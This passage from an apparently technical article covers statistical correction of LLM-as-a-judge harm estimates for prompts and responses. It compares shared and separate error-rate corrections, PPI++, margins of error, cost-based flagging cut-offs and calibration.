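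Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference of −0.2 points, but with an interval from −64 to +53.

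Fiedler shows that sharing error rates between groups causes more bias when Youden's J (recall minus the false flag rate) is smaller. He recommends reporting J for each group and the difference between them. In the biology test, J differed between the two models by 0.29 for one judge and 0.35 for the other. In Microsoft's study, J differed between prompts and responses by 0.44 for GPT-5 (0.88 and 0.43) and by 0.50 for DeepSeek. Using the same correction for prompts and responses is therefore hard to defend for either judge.

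Separate corrections remove this bias but can add a great deal of uncertainty. Suppose a team used GPT-5 to rate a very large new collection and took its error rates from Microsoft's 5,000 labelled decisions in each role. Treating those decisions as independent, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives these margins of error:

| | Harm rate | Margin with corrected judge | Margin with human labels alone |
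|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 17.1% | ±0.7 points | ±1.0 points |
| Responses | 2.9% | ±1.5 points | ±0.5 points |

Using the judge makes the estimate for prompts more precise, but for responses the team would do better to use only the human labels. This assumes that the labelled texts are a random sample of the new collection.

Another method, PPI++, gives less weight to a poor judge:

harm rate = human rate in labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in all texts − flag rate in labelled sample)

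The best value of λ for GPT-5 would be about 0.8 on prompts but only 0.2 on responses, so the estimate for responses would rely mostly on human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly favored Gemma 3, but its estimate of the difference, 14.9 points, was too high.

No correction works if a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, points out that a flag rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. A judge could easily flag nothing in a small set of responses where harm is rare.

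Even error rates measured on responses may not apply to a different set of responses. In Microsoft's study, GPT-5 flagged 48% of all harmful response decisions but at most 38% of the mild ones. If 3% of the responses in a new set were harmful, all of them mildly, and the judge flagged 35% of those, a correction based on the 48% rate would estimate the harm rate at only 2.1%.

### When errors have different costs

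A company may not want equal error rates for prompts and responses. If a false flag costs C_F and a missed harmful text costs C_M, the company should flag a text when its probability of being harmful exceeds

C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss and a false flag are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as harmful, it is 5%. A missed prompt may do little damage, because the main model can still refuse and a response filter can still catch a harmful answer, but a missed response goes straight to the user. So there is often a good case for filtering responses more strictly, even though this would produce more false flags.

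Response filtering also cannot depend on the prompt filter to find the risky conversations. Hu and colleagues calculate that reviewing only the responses to harmful prompts would have missed 32 of the 141 harmful responses, even with perfect prompt labels. But false flags on responses can also do harm. Blocking a message that directs a suicidal person to a helpline could do more damage than letting through a mildly violent history lesson, so the best cut-off depends on the type of harm as well as on whether the text is a prompt or a response.

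Equalizing recall can also create DIF where none existed. In an earlier example, an invariant judge caught 88% of harmful prompts but 62% of harmful responses because the responses were milder. Lowering its threshold for responses from 0 to −0.75 would raise their recall to 88%, but the judge would then be stricter toward a response than toward an equally harmful prompt.

Calibrating each role separately has a similar effect. Suppose a judge finds evidence in a prompt and in a response that is equally likely to appear in harmful and safe texts. With the base rates in Microsoft's study, the calibrated probability of harm is 17% for the prompt and 3% for the response. These probabilities are suitable for deciding what to block, because harmful responses are rarer than harmful prompts. But the difference doesn't show that the model made the conversation safer, since the judge found the same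 evidence of harm in both texts. A team that wants to filter texts and also compare prompts with responses should keep the judge's original scores, test those for invariance, and use the calibrated probabilities only for filtering.
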